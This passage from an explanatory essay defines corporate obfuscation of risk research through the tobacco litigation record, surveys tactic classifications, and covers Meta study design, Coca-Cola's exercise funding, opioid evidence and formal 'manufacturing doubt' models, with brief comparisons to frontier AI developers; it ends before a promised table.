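# When companies obscure research on their products' risks to delay regulation, and how AI developers compare

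## What it means to obscure research on risk

A company obscures research on risk when it deliberately makes the evidence of its product's harm look weaker, more disputed or scarcer than it has reason to believe the evidence is. Risk research here means any study, test or internal analysis of the harm a product does or could do, including work the company never publishes. Historians have documented companies obscuring such research in the tobacco, asbestos, oil and chemical industries, often when a government was considering new rules.

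In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used the tobacco industry's history as a warning for a state deciding how to govern frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They wrote that they did not mean to suggest that these developers share the tobacco companies' motives. How well the comparison holds depends on exactly what the tobacco companies did.

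### The tobacco campaign

In the early 1950s several studies tied smoking to lung cancer, and reports of experiments on mice made the idea widely known. In December 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, as the historian Allan Brandt describes in an interview with Garfield, in *Crime of the Century*. They hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. They also agreed that no company would advertise its own cigarettes as less dangerous than a rival's, according to the evidence in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in the fraud case that eventually followed.

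John Hill, who ran the firm, thought the industry should pay for medical research instead of scorning it. In Brandt's account, quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, this let the companies imply that existing studies were inadequate while posing as committed participants in science. The companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, as a result, and announced it on January 4, 1954 in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*, the advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at some 43 million Americans. In the text, which PBS reproduces, the companies conceded that nobody should lightly dismiss serious medical research, but told readers that lung cancer had many possible causes, that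 the authorities disagreed about them, and "that there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes".

The companies held this "open question" position for more than forty years. In 1969 an executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, explained why in a memo quoted by Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute. "Doubt is our product," the executive wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

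People inside the companies had much less doubt about the harms of smoking. William Farone, who worked as a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years from 1976, testified that he never spoke with a scientist there who denied that smoking causes disease. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in a confidential memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In 1977 a Philip Morris lawyer warned the company's president that research the companies had jointly funded had found that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. The D.C. Circuit said the companies' knowledge grew over the decades as they did more research. The case for deliberate deception is therefore stronger for the 1970s, when the internal record was extensive, than for the first weeks of 1954, when research outside the companies was still at an early stage.

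The United States sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under its racketeering law, which covers organized fraud. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on August 17, 2006 that Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and the other defendants had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction, secondhand smoke, "light" cigarettes and marketing to the young, and had suppressed research to keep the truth from the public and limit their exposure in court. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *The RICO case turns 10 today* (2016) quotes Kessler as writing that the companies had known many of the facts for at least fifty years and had "consistently, repeatedly, and with enormous skill and sophistication, denied these facts". But she found no proof that they had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

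The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that the penalties were light because an earlier appeals ruling had barred the government from taking the tobacco companies' past profits. Judge Kessler ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar", open their litigation documents to the public and publish corrections. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The corrections finally ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

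Tobacco is the standard case because lawsuits made so many of the industry's documents public, not necessarily because it came first. The sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco industry's research committee, which then hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods. Hockett's move makes some borrowing plausible, but it doesn't show how much the tobacco companies learned from the sugar industry.

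Four terms help to explain how the companies could keep a question open for so long.

- **Information asymmetry** means that a firm knows more about its product's risks than regulators, customers or outside scientists do. Farone testified, for instance, that the tobacco companies understood better than government scientists how smokers of "light" cigarettes make up for the missing nicotine.
- **Latency** is the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm, which for smoking and lung cancer runs to decades.
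- **Attribution** is the work of tracing a particular harm to a particular product or firm, and it is hard when, as with lung cancer, the same disease also has other causes.
- **Liability** is a firm's legal duty to pay for harm it has caused. Philip Morris still faces it: in April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts refused the company a new trial in a wrongful death suit with punitive damages of about $56 million, as the Bloomberg Government's *Philip Morris Must Pay $56 Million in Wrongful Death Suit* (2026) reported.

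### A definition in four parts

The tobacco case suggests four conditions. A firm obscures research on risk in order to hold off regulation when:

1. it has evidence that its product does or could do harm;
2. it conveys a weaker picture of that evidence to the public or to government;
3. it does so on purpose;
4. its aims include avoiding or delaying rules.

Each condition needs a different kind of proof. Laboratory reports and internal memos can establish that a firm had evidence if they predate the public statement at issue and there is proof of who read them. The 1977 warning about emphysema is good evidence of this kind because it states the finding and names the president who received it.

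An investigator shows that the firm conveyed a weaker picture of the risk by comparing its public statements with its private ones. In a 1971 television interview, Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants. His head of research had told him otherwise two years before. After an independent study in 1981 linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer, the companies' trade association, the Tobacco Institute, announced in advertisements and press releases that the study contained a statistical error. Kessler found that the industry's own consultants had told the Institute and two of the companies that there was no such error and that the study was correct.

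Purpose is harder to prove, because people seldom write down that they intend to deceive. William Kloepfer, who ran public relations at the Tobacco Institute, came close when he warned its president in a letter that their basic position was open to the charge of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". Without such a letter, courts infer intent from a pattern. The D.C. Circuit accepted this inference where a company's research consistently supported one conclusion, the company acknowledged that conclusion in internal memos, and a senior officer then told the public the opposite. The court also took the companies' long effort to hide their role in statements on secondhand smoke as a sign that they knew the statements were false.

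The 2006 ruling offers little evidence for the fourth condition, because it concerned fraud on consumers, and the common purpose Kessler found was to obtain smokers' money. She also set aside six of the alleged acts, all of them testimony to Congress, as constitutionally protected. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* offers some evidence about regulation, citing a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. In the paper's reading, companies knew that voluntary marketing codes did not work and promoted them partly to keep mandatory rules away. This shows that companies aimed to avoid regulation, but by promoting voluntary codes rather than by obscuring research.

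Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes more direct evidence, the notes of a 1988 industry meeting in London. Philip Morris proposed to organize teams of scientists in key countries "to keep the controversy alive" over secondhand smoke. Bero explains that policymakers act more easily when experts agree, so a company can slow or prevent a rule by making experts appear divided, even if it never wins the scientific argument. Since smoking restrictions threatened sales, it is reasonable to infer from the notes that the company aimed to hold off regulation, though they don't say so outright.

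The fourth condition also excludes firms that misrepresent their research only to sell more of the product. Such a firm has deceived its customers, and may owe them a great deal, but it has not obscured research to delay regulation. A single press release can serve both aims, so the definition requires only that delaying regulation be one of them.

### What the definition leaves out

Scientists often disagree about risk in good faith. Scientific American's *Doubt Is Their Product* (2005) points out that researchers cannot feed people poison to see which dose causes cancer. They rely instead on animal tests and on exposures that have already happened, and both leave room for argument. Manufactured doubt is the form of obfuscation that uses this room for argument to make a settled or well-supported finding appear open.

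Scholars who study disputes over risky technologies distinguish intellectual skepticism, which people voice to understand a question better, from politicized skepticism, which they voice in public for another purpose, such as defeating a regulation. The difference is the motive, and a person can have both motives, so the same statement can be both kinds of skepticism.

In 1992, the US Environmental Protection Agency classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen, over the tobacco industry's objections to the agency's choice of studies and its statistics. Bero, a critic of the industry, writes that the agency revised and improved its report in response to valid criticisms, but that the sheer volume of industry comments probably delayed its release. Judging whether a particular objection was sound would have required checking the statistics rather than the industry's motive, and the campaign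 could still have been at fault even if the objection was sound.

Ordinary trade secrecy is also different from obscuring research on risk. In the racketeering case, the court let each company mark as confidential any material that it believed in good faith to have "independent economic value", and the public version of the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) omits those passages. A tobacco blend or a marketing plan fits that description, and keeping it secret doesn't mislead anyone about cancer. Even after finding fraud, Kessler refused to order the companies to publish all the health and safety information in their files. Secrecy becomes obfuscation when a firm hides a finding about harm to make the evidence look weaker than it is, or tells the public something that the hidden finding contradicts.

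Companies may also lobby openly. In the 1960s, tobacco firms pressed for a one-line warning on cigarette packs and fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones, as Bommasani and colleagues recount. A company that tells legislators a rule will cost too much, or that a smaller warning will do, is making an argument they can weigh. American law protects such lobbying under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine. The D.C. Circuit held that this protection does not cover statements the speaker knows to be false, and the definition used here draws a similar line. A company that argues against a rule is lobbying, but if it misreports the evidence for the rule, even in the same meeting, it is obscuring research.

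Negligence differs from obscuring research because a negligent firm does not intend to make anyone think its product is safer than the evidence suggests. A firm that carelessly overlooks a danger or misreads its own data may still cause as much harm as one that lies, and its customers may have as good a claim for damages.

Regulatory capture, in which an agency or a law comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, can happen without anyone misstating a study. The National Cancer Institute once invited tobacco representatives onto the committee planning its work on less hazardous cigarettes because it assumed that manufacturers wanted such a product and knew things the institute did not. An industry with that kind of access could steer an agency's priorities while describing every experiment accurately. A company can also deceive a regulator that is independent of it.

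### Three hard cases

A company that never tests its product for harm may well be negligent, but it has not obscured anything if it has no evidence and makes no claim about safety. If it announces that it has "seen no evidence of harm," however, it lets listeners assume that it looked. If it avoided looking so that it could say this, the statement is deliberately misleading.

Stopping research is different from never starting it. In a 1986 memo that Bero quotes, Brown & Williamson lawyer J. K. Wells advised that the parent company should "cease producing information" abroad that would help people suing over smoking. Such advice makes sense only for someone who already has a fair idea of what the research will find. It counts as an attempt to make evidence scarcer, and the company had plenty of earlier evidence to satisfy the first condition. But the memo concerns lawsuits, so tying it to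 regulation would require further proof.

A harder case is the executive who sincerely believes the reassuring view, and the tobacco companies argued sincerity in their defense. R.J. Reynolds (2010) told the Supreme Court that its statements were opinions in ongoing scientific disputes, and that nobody had found that any individual at the companies said something they believed to be false. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's appeal opinion, which upheld findings that senior officers knew their statements were false or misleading and cited Cullman's interview as direct evidence. But the objection has some merit, since the court itself doubted that a court may infer an intention to deceive by combining what different employees know. It looked instead to the people who "made, ordered, or approved" each statement.

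That rule also suits this definition. If a spokesperson believes a press release but the head of research approved it knowing it was wrong, the firm acted on purpose. The firm was merely mistaken if everyone involved weighed the evidence honestly and reached a reassuring conclusion that was wrong. An executive who takes care not to find out falls between these cases. The court held that reckless disregard for the truth is enough for fraud, and it is enough here, but outsiders often can't tell recklessness from wishful thinking, since people easily think well of a product their income depends on. Without internal documents, the fair verdict on such an executive is usually that purpose remains unproven.

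A company can obscure research on risk even with a true statement. Cigarette makers argued that "light" only described the tar ratings from a standard test. But smokers of light cigarettes puff more often and more deeply, mostly without noticing, until they get their usual dose of nicotine, and they take in extra tar with it. A 1978 memo at British American Tobacco acknowledged that most habitual smokers do this. The court found that the labels were not always true, since some light cigarettes had higher ratings than regular ones from the same company. It added that literal truth would not have been a defense, because a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker intends it to create a false belief.

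The definition refers to a weaker *picture* because a statement can mislead even when few people would dispute it. The Frank Statement said that lung cancer has many possible causes, but in an advertisement about smoking, that sentence encouraged smokers to discount smoking as a cause. Every short statement leaves something out, so a missing caveat proves little by itself. An omission obscures the risk only if it changes what a reasonable reader would conclude about the harm and someone at the firm wanted that change.

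## How firms mislead with research

A company that wants to make a risk look smaller can act at any stage, from planning a study to drafting a regulation. It can choose what to study, withhold the results, fund outside researchers, dispute unfavorable findings, or press governments to demand more proof. Most of these tactics don't require inventing data, so they are difficult to prove and even more difficult to punish.

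### Two lists of techniques

Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) give the fullest classification of these tactics in *The Science for Profit Model*. They gathered 68 texts on corporate influence over science through database searches, bibliographies, web alerts and expert recommendations, then coded them line by line. They began with six categories from an earlier comparison of five industries and added more as needed. Their model has 5 broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific techniques. It covers eight industries: alcohol, chemicals, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and tobacco.

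*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) examines five cases, chosen because they were already well documented. These are the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the weedkiller maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank whose physicists played down global warming. The paper lists 28 tactics, five of which appeared in every case: attacking the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable people, misrepresenting data, using hyperbolic language such as "junk science", and influencing government.

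| Where the firm acts | Strategies in the five-part model | Nearest of the 28 tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct and publication of research | Fund "safe" research; hide or prevent risky research; control study design; suppress bad results | Suppress incriminating information; blame other causes; contribute misleading literature; abuse peer review |
| Interpretation | Promote criteria for attacking studies; reanalyse other people's data; attack science and scientists | Attack study design; define how to measure harm; abuse data requests; attack opponents |
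| Reach | Hire messengers; package science for lay readers; hold events; court the press | Host conferences; develop a PR strategy; appeal to mass media |
| Use in policymaking | Install industry-friendly standards of evidence; secure reforms that favour industry evidence | Influence government; impede regulation |
| Trust in the industry | Build credibility; conceal the industry's role | Recruit reputable people; pose as a defender of health; obscure involvement |

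The lists overlap heavily. Legg and colleagues cover in more detail how companies shape the rules for using evidence, while Goldberg and Vandenberg include rhetorical tricks, such as straw men and slippery slopes, that are common in political arguments of all kinds.

Neither list shows how common the techniques are. The 68 texts concern companies that somebody already suspected, and the totals depend on how many documents have become public. Legg and colleagues found all 19 of the narrower strategies in tobacco but only 10 in gambling, and they attribute the gap partly to the lawsuits that opened the tobacco files. Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that their five shared tactics are the most effective ones and the strongest sign that an industry is manufacturing doubt. Their method can't support either claim, because they didn't measure the tactics' effects or study honest companies for comparison.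 Honest companies also hire respected experts and criticize studies they think are wrong, so the lists are more useful for deciding where to look than for judging whether a company is guilty.

A third scheme applies the same history to developers of general-purpose AI. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall sort the practices by what information a firm generates, who gets to see it, how credible it seems, and whether the firm acknowledges the risk. The last category, which fits executives who deliberately avoid learning about a risk, has no heading of its own in the two older lists.

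### Burying a result, or designing one

The simplest method is to keep unfavorable results inside the company. When Philip Morris's research on nicotine addiction in rats produced such results, the company told the lead scientist to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish, according to an account quoted by Legg and colleagues. Gambling companies have made scientists sign away their right to publish. Firms can also make sure that no result exists, as lawyers advised British American Tobacco to do in Canada, Germany, Brazil and elsewhere, for fear of lawsuits.

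Technology companies are in an unusual position here, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out. Most manufacturers have to decide to study their product's effects, but a social media company learns about harmful posts just by moderating them. It is therefore more likely to come across a harm in the ordinary course of business, and its researchers usually need permission to publish. (Several Meta employees have accused that company of suppressing what they found.)

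Even a company that plans to publish its research can choose a study that is unlikely to find harm. In Papua New Guinea, a mining company underestimated the damage from its mine by not measuring certain variables and ignoring background levels of chemicals. Experiments on social media often ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks. If depression or extremism builds up over years of use, a few weeks away may not undo it, so the experiment could find little effect even if the harm is real.

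A study's statistical threshold also affects which results count as significant. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Meta's researchers used a looser threshold of 0.1 in a published study of the benefits to users' well-being. When Meta and academics studied possible political harm around the 2020 US election, they applied a strict correction for the number of outcomes they had tested, because a few out of many tests will look significant by chance. One of those studies found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people withdrew from the platform. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the result as significant. Both values are below the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being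 study.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this design bias. It doesn't prove bad faith, because correcting for many tests is good practice and Bak-Coleman's team picked these examples rather than counting the thresholds in all of Meta's research. Someone who read only the election paper would have no reason to object to it. The problem appears only when someone compares the two papers, which few readers of either would think to do.

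Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the election research was under way. The first papers did not mention them, and the problem came to light only after publication. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures their pollution. Meta may have had good reasons to clean up its platforms around an election, but because the papers omitted the measures, reviewers and editors did not know that conditions were better than usual.

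### Publishing, funding and what the money buys

Selective sharing means publicizing only the genuine results that favour the firm. Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and turn out to vote. These findings may well be true, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody outside the company knows what else it studied. A drug company can get a similar effect by publishing the same trial repeatedly. One trial of the antipsychotic Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names, so a doctor who searched the literature could have mistaken it for six trials.

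A company can benefit from outside scientists, who are more persuasive than its own, without corrupting them. In industrial selection, it funds independent scientists whose methods or views already favour it and doesn't interfere with their work. Makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats did this with researchers whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective. According to an essay in Zócalo Public Square, these researchers did the work they would have done anyway, but produced more of it and spread it more widely, and thousands of people died as a result. Their success also brought them prestige, which gave them influence over what others in the field could publish.

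In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero investigated why review articles on passive smoking disagreed. They collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995, rated their quality, and checked whether the authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, industry affiliation was the only factor that still predicted the conclusion. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were about 88 times higher for affiliated authors. This estimate is imprecise because only two affiliated reviews reached a different conclusion, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval (16 to 477) is very large.

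Medicine in general shows a much smaller effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 update by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also matched their results less well than those of other studies. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had too little data to tell whether sponsorship affected reports of side effects.

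More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* counted 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials probably report favourable results more often than most trials do, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than either percentage.

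None of these studies can show whether companies changed researchers' opinions or chose researchers who already agreed with them. The tobacco companies, for example, could have sought out reviewers who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. Drug companies may also mostly pay for trials that they expect to succeed, which could explain favorable results without bias. The Cochrane reviewers instead suspect a bias that the usual checks miss, since sponsored studies did as well as others on most of those checks and better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who got which treatment. One likely source of this bias is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another product from the same company, or with a different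 dose of the same drug. Even if it is flawless, such a trial can leave open whether a competitor's drug works better.

### Coca-Cola and the other cause

Coca-Cola has spent years funding and promoting research on exercise. It did so after the evidence that sugary drinks contribute to weight gain, diabetes and heart disease had become too strong to deny outright, and after policymakers had begun to regulate soda. The company paid for the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of researchers who argued that exercise was the best way to lose weight. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the campaign in 2017 but did not accuse anyone of fraud or bad research.

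In *Industrial Distraction*, Freeborn and O'Connor (2024) use this case to show how accurate research on one cause of a harm can lower people's belief in another cause. Their argument uses a causal model, which lists the possible causes of an outcome and its probability under each combination of them. In their example, the outcome is a rise in obesity and the probabilities are invented.

| Sugary drinks a cause? | Inactivity a cause? | Probability of a rise in obesity |
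|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Suppose a reader starts with even odds on each cause and treats the causes as independent, so all four rows are equally likely. The reader then learns that obesity has risen. The four probabilities add up to 2.6, and the two rows with sugary drinks account for 1.7 of that, so the reader's probability that the drinks are a cause rises from 0.5 to 1.7/2.6, or about 0.65.

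Next, research on exercise makes the reader certain that inactivity is a cause. That rules out the two rows without it. The remaining rows have probabilities of 0.8 without sugary drinks and 0.9 with them, so belief in the drinks falls to 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53. The exercise research has removed roughly four-fifths of the suspicion that the rise in obesity had created, without mentioning sugary drinks. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The reader has reasoned correctly from what they know.

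Beliefs about how *strongly* soda acts can shift in the same way. In another version of the example, the reader is 80% sure that people drink a lot of soda and 80% sure that they are inactive. New research then raises the estimated chance that inactivity by itself causes a rise in obesity from 0.8 to 0.9, and the chance that both together do from 0.9 to 0.95. If the reader's overall expectation of a rise in obesity stays the same, the estimate for soda by itself drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

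The effect is large here because either cause alone is almost enough to produce the harm. If each cause instead doubled the risk, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, belief in the drinks would stay at two in three after the news about inactivity. Distraction therefore works best when people see the two causes as rival explanations, which gives a company a reason to present them that way.

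Exercise does matter, and Coca-Cola's research may improve what people believe about it. But Freeborn and O'Connor argue that the company chose which cause people would hear about, and that someone who hears a lot about inactivity and little about sugar can end up with a distorted view of both. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues that found a similar imbalance in food industry funding: 40% of the industry-sponsored projects looked at physical inactivity and 10% at highly processed food.

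Companies in several industries have funded research into other possible causes of the diseases linked to their products. R.J. Reynolds spent more than $45 million on research at Harvard, Yale and other universities into causes of disease such as genetics, stress and personality, according to the History News Network. Sugar companies were funding research on dietary fat while the British Egg Marketing Board and the National Dairy Council were funding research on sugar and heart disease.

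The model can't show why a company funds particular research, so it can't establish whether Coca-Cola funded the exercise research to make soda look less to blame.

### Why the data can all be true

People tend to treat the research they come across as a fair sample of what there is to know, and most of these techniques exploit that habit. Scientists could run a thousand honest studies on soda and obesity. Some would be about sugar and others about exercise, some would last weeks and others decades, and a few would miss a real effect by chance. Without changing any data, a company with enough money can influence which of these studies are carried out, which are published, and which of the published ones legislators see. A legislator can then reason correctly from ten sound studies and still reach the wrong conclusion, because someone with an interest in the answer selected them.

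Science's usual safeguards offer little protection because they mostly test one study at a time. Peer reviewers ask whether a paper's methods support its conclusions. Replication tests whether a result holds up, so a true finding about exercise will pass. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly file their plan before they begin, makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that a company that already holds the data can look at the answer before deciding whether to file a plan.

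Using genuine data is also safer for a company than forging results, which can end careers and lose lawsuits. A grant to a respected scientist looks like a public service. Some companies have lied about research anyway, as the tobacco trial showed.

### Raising the standard of proof

When independent scientists publish damaging findings, a company can argue that the research isn't good enough. Tobacco companies did this with second-hand smoke by promoting a rule that regulators should disregard any relative risk of two or less. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who are not. For second-hand smoke, it is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the rule would have excluded any study that measured those risks accurately.

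A relative risk of 1.3 can still mean many sick people. If 10 in every 1,000 unexposed people develop heart disease over some period, 13 in every 1,000 exposed people would. Among ten million exposed people, that would be 30,000 extra cases, all of which regulators would have ignored under the companies' rule.

The idea behind the rule was reasonable, but a fixed cut-off takes no account of how much evidence there is. Small differences in risk are hard to measure, and they can come from something else, such as a difference in diet between people who live with smokers and people who don't. As late as 2003, *Effect of passive smoking on health*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, described the impact as still in dispute and explained that researchers had pooled many studies because measuring such small risks required large numbers of people. That is a good reason to collect more evidence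 when an effect is small. But a relative risk of 1.3 that appears in dozens of large, careful studies is more believable than a relative risk of 3 from a single small one.

Legg and colleagues recount that the companies adapted their criteria from Chemical Manufacturers Association guidelines and publicized them through campaigns for "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology". Such standards tend to change depending on the evidence. Legg and colleagues quote Egilman and Billings, who observed that companies ask for animal studies when a substance causes cancer in people but not in animals, and for human studies when the reverse is true. Each demand sounds reasonable alone, but almost nothing short of complete agreement would satisfy both.

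Companies can also reanalyse a study's data. After a study linked beryllium, a metal used in weapons, to lung cancer, industry-paid scientists changed some of the settings in the analysis until the increase in lung cancer was no longer statistically significant. The industry then cited their version against independent research. Reanalysis is a normal part of science and sometimes uncovers real errors, so industry funding doesn't show which analysis was better.

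Attacks on researchers are easier to judge because they don't address the evidence. The lead industry called a scientist who studied lead's effects on children an "over-emotional, untrustworthy anti-lead fanatic". R.J. Reynolds went to court and obtained the data from a study that had found children responded well to Joe Camel, the cartoon mascot of one of the company's cigarette brands. The data included personal information about the participants. Syngenta attacked a vocal critic whose research suggested that atrazine disrupts the hormones of aquatic animals. Scientists who see what happened to a colleague may decide to study something else, so less evidence is produced even if no one suppresses a result.

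### Making weak evidence look strong

Companies' messages about research have more influence when they seem to come from someone else. Hill & Knowlton, the tobacco companies' public relations firm, later worked for the chemical industry on dioxin, a toxic by-product of some industrial processes. It trained friendly scientists to speak to the press and arranged more than 400 media interviews in five months. Coca-Cola set up a Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which gave health professionals the company's view of nutrition under a neutral name. Philip Morris openly ran a research programme and considered, when choosing grants, whether a project "would enhance the credibility of the company". The tobacco industry also paid for studies of indoor pollutants other than smoke through a Center for Indoor Air Research, whose name did not mention tobacco. According to Legg and colleagues,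 companies advertise their links to science when those links help them and hide them when they don't.

Tobacco companies cast doubt on strong evidence of harm, but the makers of opioid painkillers needed doctors to trust thin evidence of safety. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) traced how the industry used research to support five inaccurate claims: that opioids work for chronic pain not caused by cancer, that patients rarely become addicted, that apparent addiction may really be undertreated pain, that no dose is too high, and that screening can identify the patients at risk. They found 15 scientific articles that supporters had used to back these claims and searched for the articles' titles in an archive of documents from opioid lawsuits. The titles appeared in 3,666 documents.

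Some of the articles contained very little evidence. The best known was a one-paragraph letter to a medical journal in 1980, which reported how often hospital patients became addicted but not how long anyone had followed them. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, gave its sales force a template letter for doctors who were worried about addiction. The template cited the 1980 letter and misstated how long the patients had been on opioids. The idea of "pseudoaddiction", that apparent addiction may be undertreated pain, came from a 1989 report on a single patient. By 2014, a guide for clinicians who treat homeless people recommended ruling out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a substance use disorder. The guide's writers may not have known how little evidence supported the idea, because they had little reason to check once enough textbooks, courses and guidelines had repeated it.

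Many of the 15 articles' authors had at some point worked for opioid companies as consultants or advisers, or received grants from them, and some did not disclose this. Gupta and colleagues did not measure whether the articles changed what doctors prescribed, and their archive did not yet include the documents from Purdue's settlement. Prescription opioid use in the United States quadrupled between 1999 and 2011, but sales visits, payments to doctors and a real shortage of good pain treatments also encouraged prescribing.

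The case only partly fits the definition of obscuring research to delay regulation, because many of the documents that cited the articles were meant to persuade doctors. However, applications to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose approval the drugs needed, also listed several of the articles as references without discussing them. This made the evidence look more extensive to the agency than it was.

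### Writing the standard into the rules

If a company can get its preferred standard of evidence written into law, the standard will apply to every later study, and the company won't have to dispute each one from scratch. In the 1990s the tobacco industry lobbied for European Union rules on assessing studies of people and animals that would have barred regulators from regulating a product unless the relative risk was above two. That effort failed, but in the United States Philip Morris was the driving force behind the Information Quality Act, which made agencies write quality guidelines for the science they use and let outsiders, including companies, challenge that science. Over the next five years, the chemical, food and fossil fuel industries used the act to challenge individual studies over small flaws, although agencies usually based their findings of risk on many studies together.

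British American Tobacco also campaigned in Europe for reforms, now called "Better Regulation", that required officials to estimate what a proposed rule would cost business and to consult the affected companies early. Legg and colleagues regard the reforms as a way to fill policymaking with industry evidence, and they cite research showing that the company expected the reforms to make public health rules harder to pass. Many people with no stake in tobacco also think that governments should count the cost of a rule before adopting it. But British American Tobacco worked partly through a think tank, the European Policy Centre, which concealed the company's role, so officials weighing the reforms could not take into account who wanted them and why.

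## When misleading the public pays, in three formal models

Casting doubt on research costs money, and a company can lose more than it saved if people find out. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to work out what would have to be true of a harm, an audience and a government for the effort to make business sense anyway. These models can't show what any company did.

### A government that follows public opinion

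*Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models an industry whose pollution may or may not be harmful. Scientists run experiments to estimate the probability that it is. The government wants what is best for its citizens, but it acts on their beliefs about the pollution, even when those differ from scientists' beliefs. The industry can pay for reports that find the pollution harmless, and citizens give each report the same weight as an independent experiment.

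The citizens' belief is then

q = p / (p + (1 − p)k^m)

where p is the scientists' probability of harm, q is the citizens' probability, m is the number of industry reports and k is the weight of one report. The weight is greater than 1 and depends on how reliable experiments are. If an experiment gives the right answer two times in three, it is twice as likely to be right as wrong, and k is 2.

The formula is easier to follow in odds, because each report divides the citizens' odds of harm by k. Suppose k is 2 and scientists put the probability of harm at 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1. One report lowers the citizens' odds to 2 to 1, a second to even, and a third to 1 to 2, so three reports move citizens from 0.80 to 0.33. If scientists are at 0.99, the odds start at 99 to 1, and the industry needs nearly eight reports to bring citizens to 0.33. The early reports have little effect, with the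 first moving citizens only from 0.99 to 0.98, while the seventh moves them from 0.61 to 0.44.

### Why the effort rises and then stops

The industry's gain from a report also depends on the cost of regulation. In the simplest version of the model, every unit of pollution does the same damage, so the government cuts pollution in proportion to the citizens' belief in harm. Each further cut costs the industry more than the last, and the total cost rises with the square of that belief. If regulation would cost the industry 100 when citizens are certain of harm, it costs 100q² at belief q.

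Now let the industry buy a little more reporting (the model allows fractions of a report). This lowers q at a rate of ln(k) × q(1 − q) per report, and each unit of q is worth 200q to the industry, so the gain per report is

200 × ln(k) × q²(1 − q).

The last part of this expression, q²(1 − q), is close to zero when q is near 0 or 1. If citizens hardly believe in the harm, regulation is already light and there is little to save, and if they are almost certain of it, one more report barely changes their minds. The gain is largest at q = 2/3.

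Suppose a report costs 10 and k is still 2. The gain falls to 10 when citizens' belief has dropped to about 0.33. Past that point, further reports cost more than they save, so the industry aims for 0.33. The table compares the industry's costs with and without a campaign to reach that level.

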